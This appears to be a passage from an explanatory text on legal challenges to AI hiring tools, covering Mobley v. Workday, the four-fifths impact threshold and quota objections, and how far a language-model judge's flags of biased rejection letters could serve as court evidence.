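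On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, but the claimant needs evidence to win. A program that treats every group alike could still reject one man a hundred times because it scores his applications badly for reasons unrelated to group membership. To prove disparate impact, Mobley needs selection rates for older and younger applicants, and for Black and white applicants, across jobs that used the software. He also has to show that the software caused the difference in rates, rather than the employers' own requirements or recruiters' later decisions.

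Workday and its customers hold most of that evidence, so Mobley's lawyers have to obtain it through the court. The disability claim is even harder to support with numbers because applicants often do not disclose a disability. Employers can defend against the age claim more easily than against a Title VII claim because federal law lets them rely on a reasonable factor other than age.

If the court ordered access to the software, an expert could resubmit real applications with only the graduation year changed. This test would not detect a penalty for other traits, such as an unusually long work history. Asking a model judge to read Mobley's rejection letters would reveal very little if the letters were standard messages.

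### Thresholds and quotas

The case for a numerical threshold is that anyone with the counts can check it, and an employer that fails it has to explain itself. Burrows describes a trucking company that rejected women as drivers because of a test. Many of the women had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job. The EEOC won a settlement in 2021 under disparate-impact law, without having to prove that the company meant to exclude women or to find a suspicious sentence in a rejection letter.

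However, pooled data can meet a threshold even when some of the jobs or employers in it do not. The pymetrics records passed the four-fifths rule when the researchers pooled every job, but failed it in many individual positions. Local Law 144 allows the same problem, because an audit can combine data from several employers that use a tool. An employer with poor results may be able to post a respectable ratio that comes mostly from other firms.

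The Office of Legal Counsel objects that a threshold turns into a quota. The hiring firm with an impact ratio of 0.68, which interviewed 136 of 400 women, would reach 0.8 by interviewing 24 more. It had rejected 48 qualified women, so better screening that found half of them would be enough. The firm could also lower the bar for women until the ratio reached 0.8. Title VII forbids that, because since 1991 it has banned adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. The same ban probably rules out correcting a hiring program with the group-specific adjustments that Hardt and colleagues devised.

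Employers have a real incentive to make a quiet, illegal adjustment instead of running a validity study, which takes longer and costs more. But this shows only an incentive, and Burrows objects that the Justice Department has no evidence for its claim that the law forces employers to favour some groups. The incentive is also weaker when failing the threshold leads only to a demand for validation, because an employer with a valid tool and no equally good alternative can keep it, whatever the ratio. The quota objection is stronger against a rule that treats 0.8 as a pass mark, which the 1978 guidelines do not do.

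If a law requires an employer to examine its system for bias but does not specify a measure, the employer can choose one after seeing the results. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting providers choose their own metrics but requiring them to define those metrics in advance, so that a regulator can hold them to their choice.

### A model judge's report in court

A model judge can help lawyers find evidence. Suppose the hiring firm has to hand over the chatbot's 1,000 letters in a lawsuit, and the applicants' lawyers run the model judge described earlier, which flags 135 of them. The lawyers read those 135 and keep the 40 that are biased, including the one that warns a mother about the long hours. The court can read those 40 letters itself, so the model's mistakes no longer matter for them. If a letter shows that the firm treated mothers differently from fathers, it supports a claim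 of disparate treatment, which the federal retreat does not affect.

The lawyers could not present the 135 flags as a measurement. Federal courts require expert evidence to come from reliable methods, and under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) a judge may consider, among other factors, a method's known or potential error rate. Heuristic screening would do badly on that factor, but an expert could offer a rate corrected with human labels.

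A claim of disparate impact in hiring concerns who got interviews, which the firm's log records directly. Even a well-measured rate of biased letters would not establish that claim.

The firm would find it equally hard to use the language-model judge in its defence. If the judge had flagged nothing, the applicants' lawyers would ask how many biased letters it would have caught. In California, the firm could still offer the screening as evidence that it tried to avoid discrimination, and the court would decide how much weight to give it.
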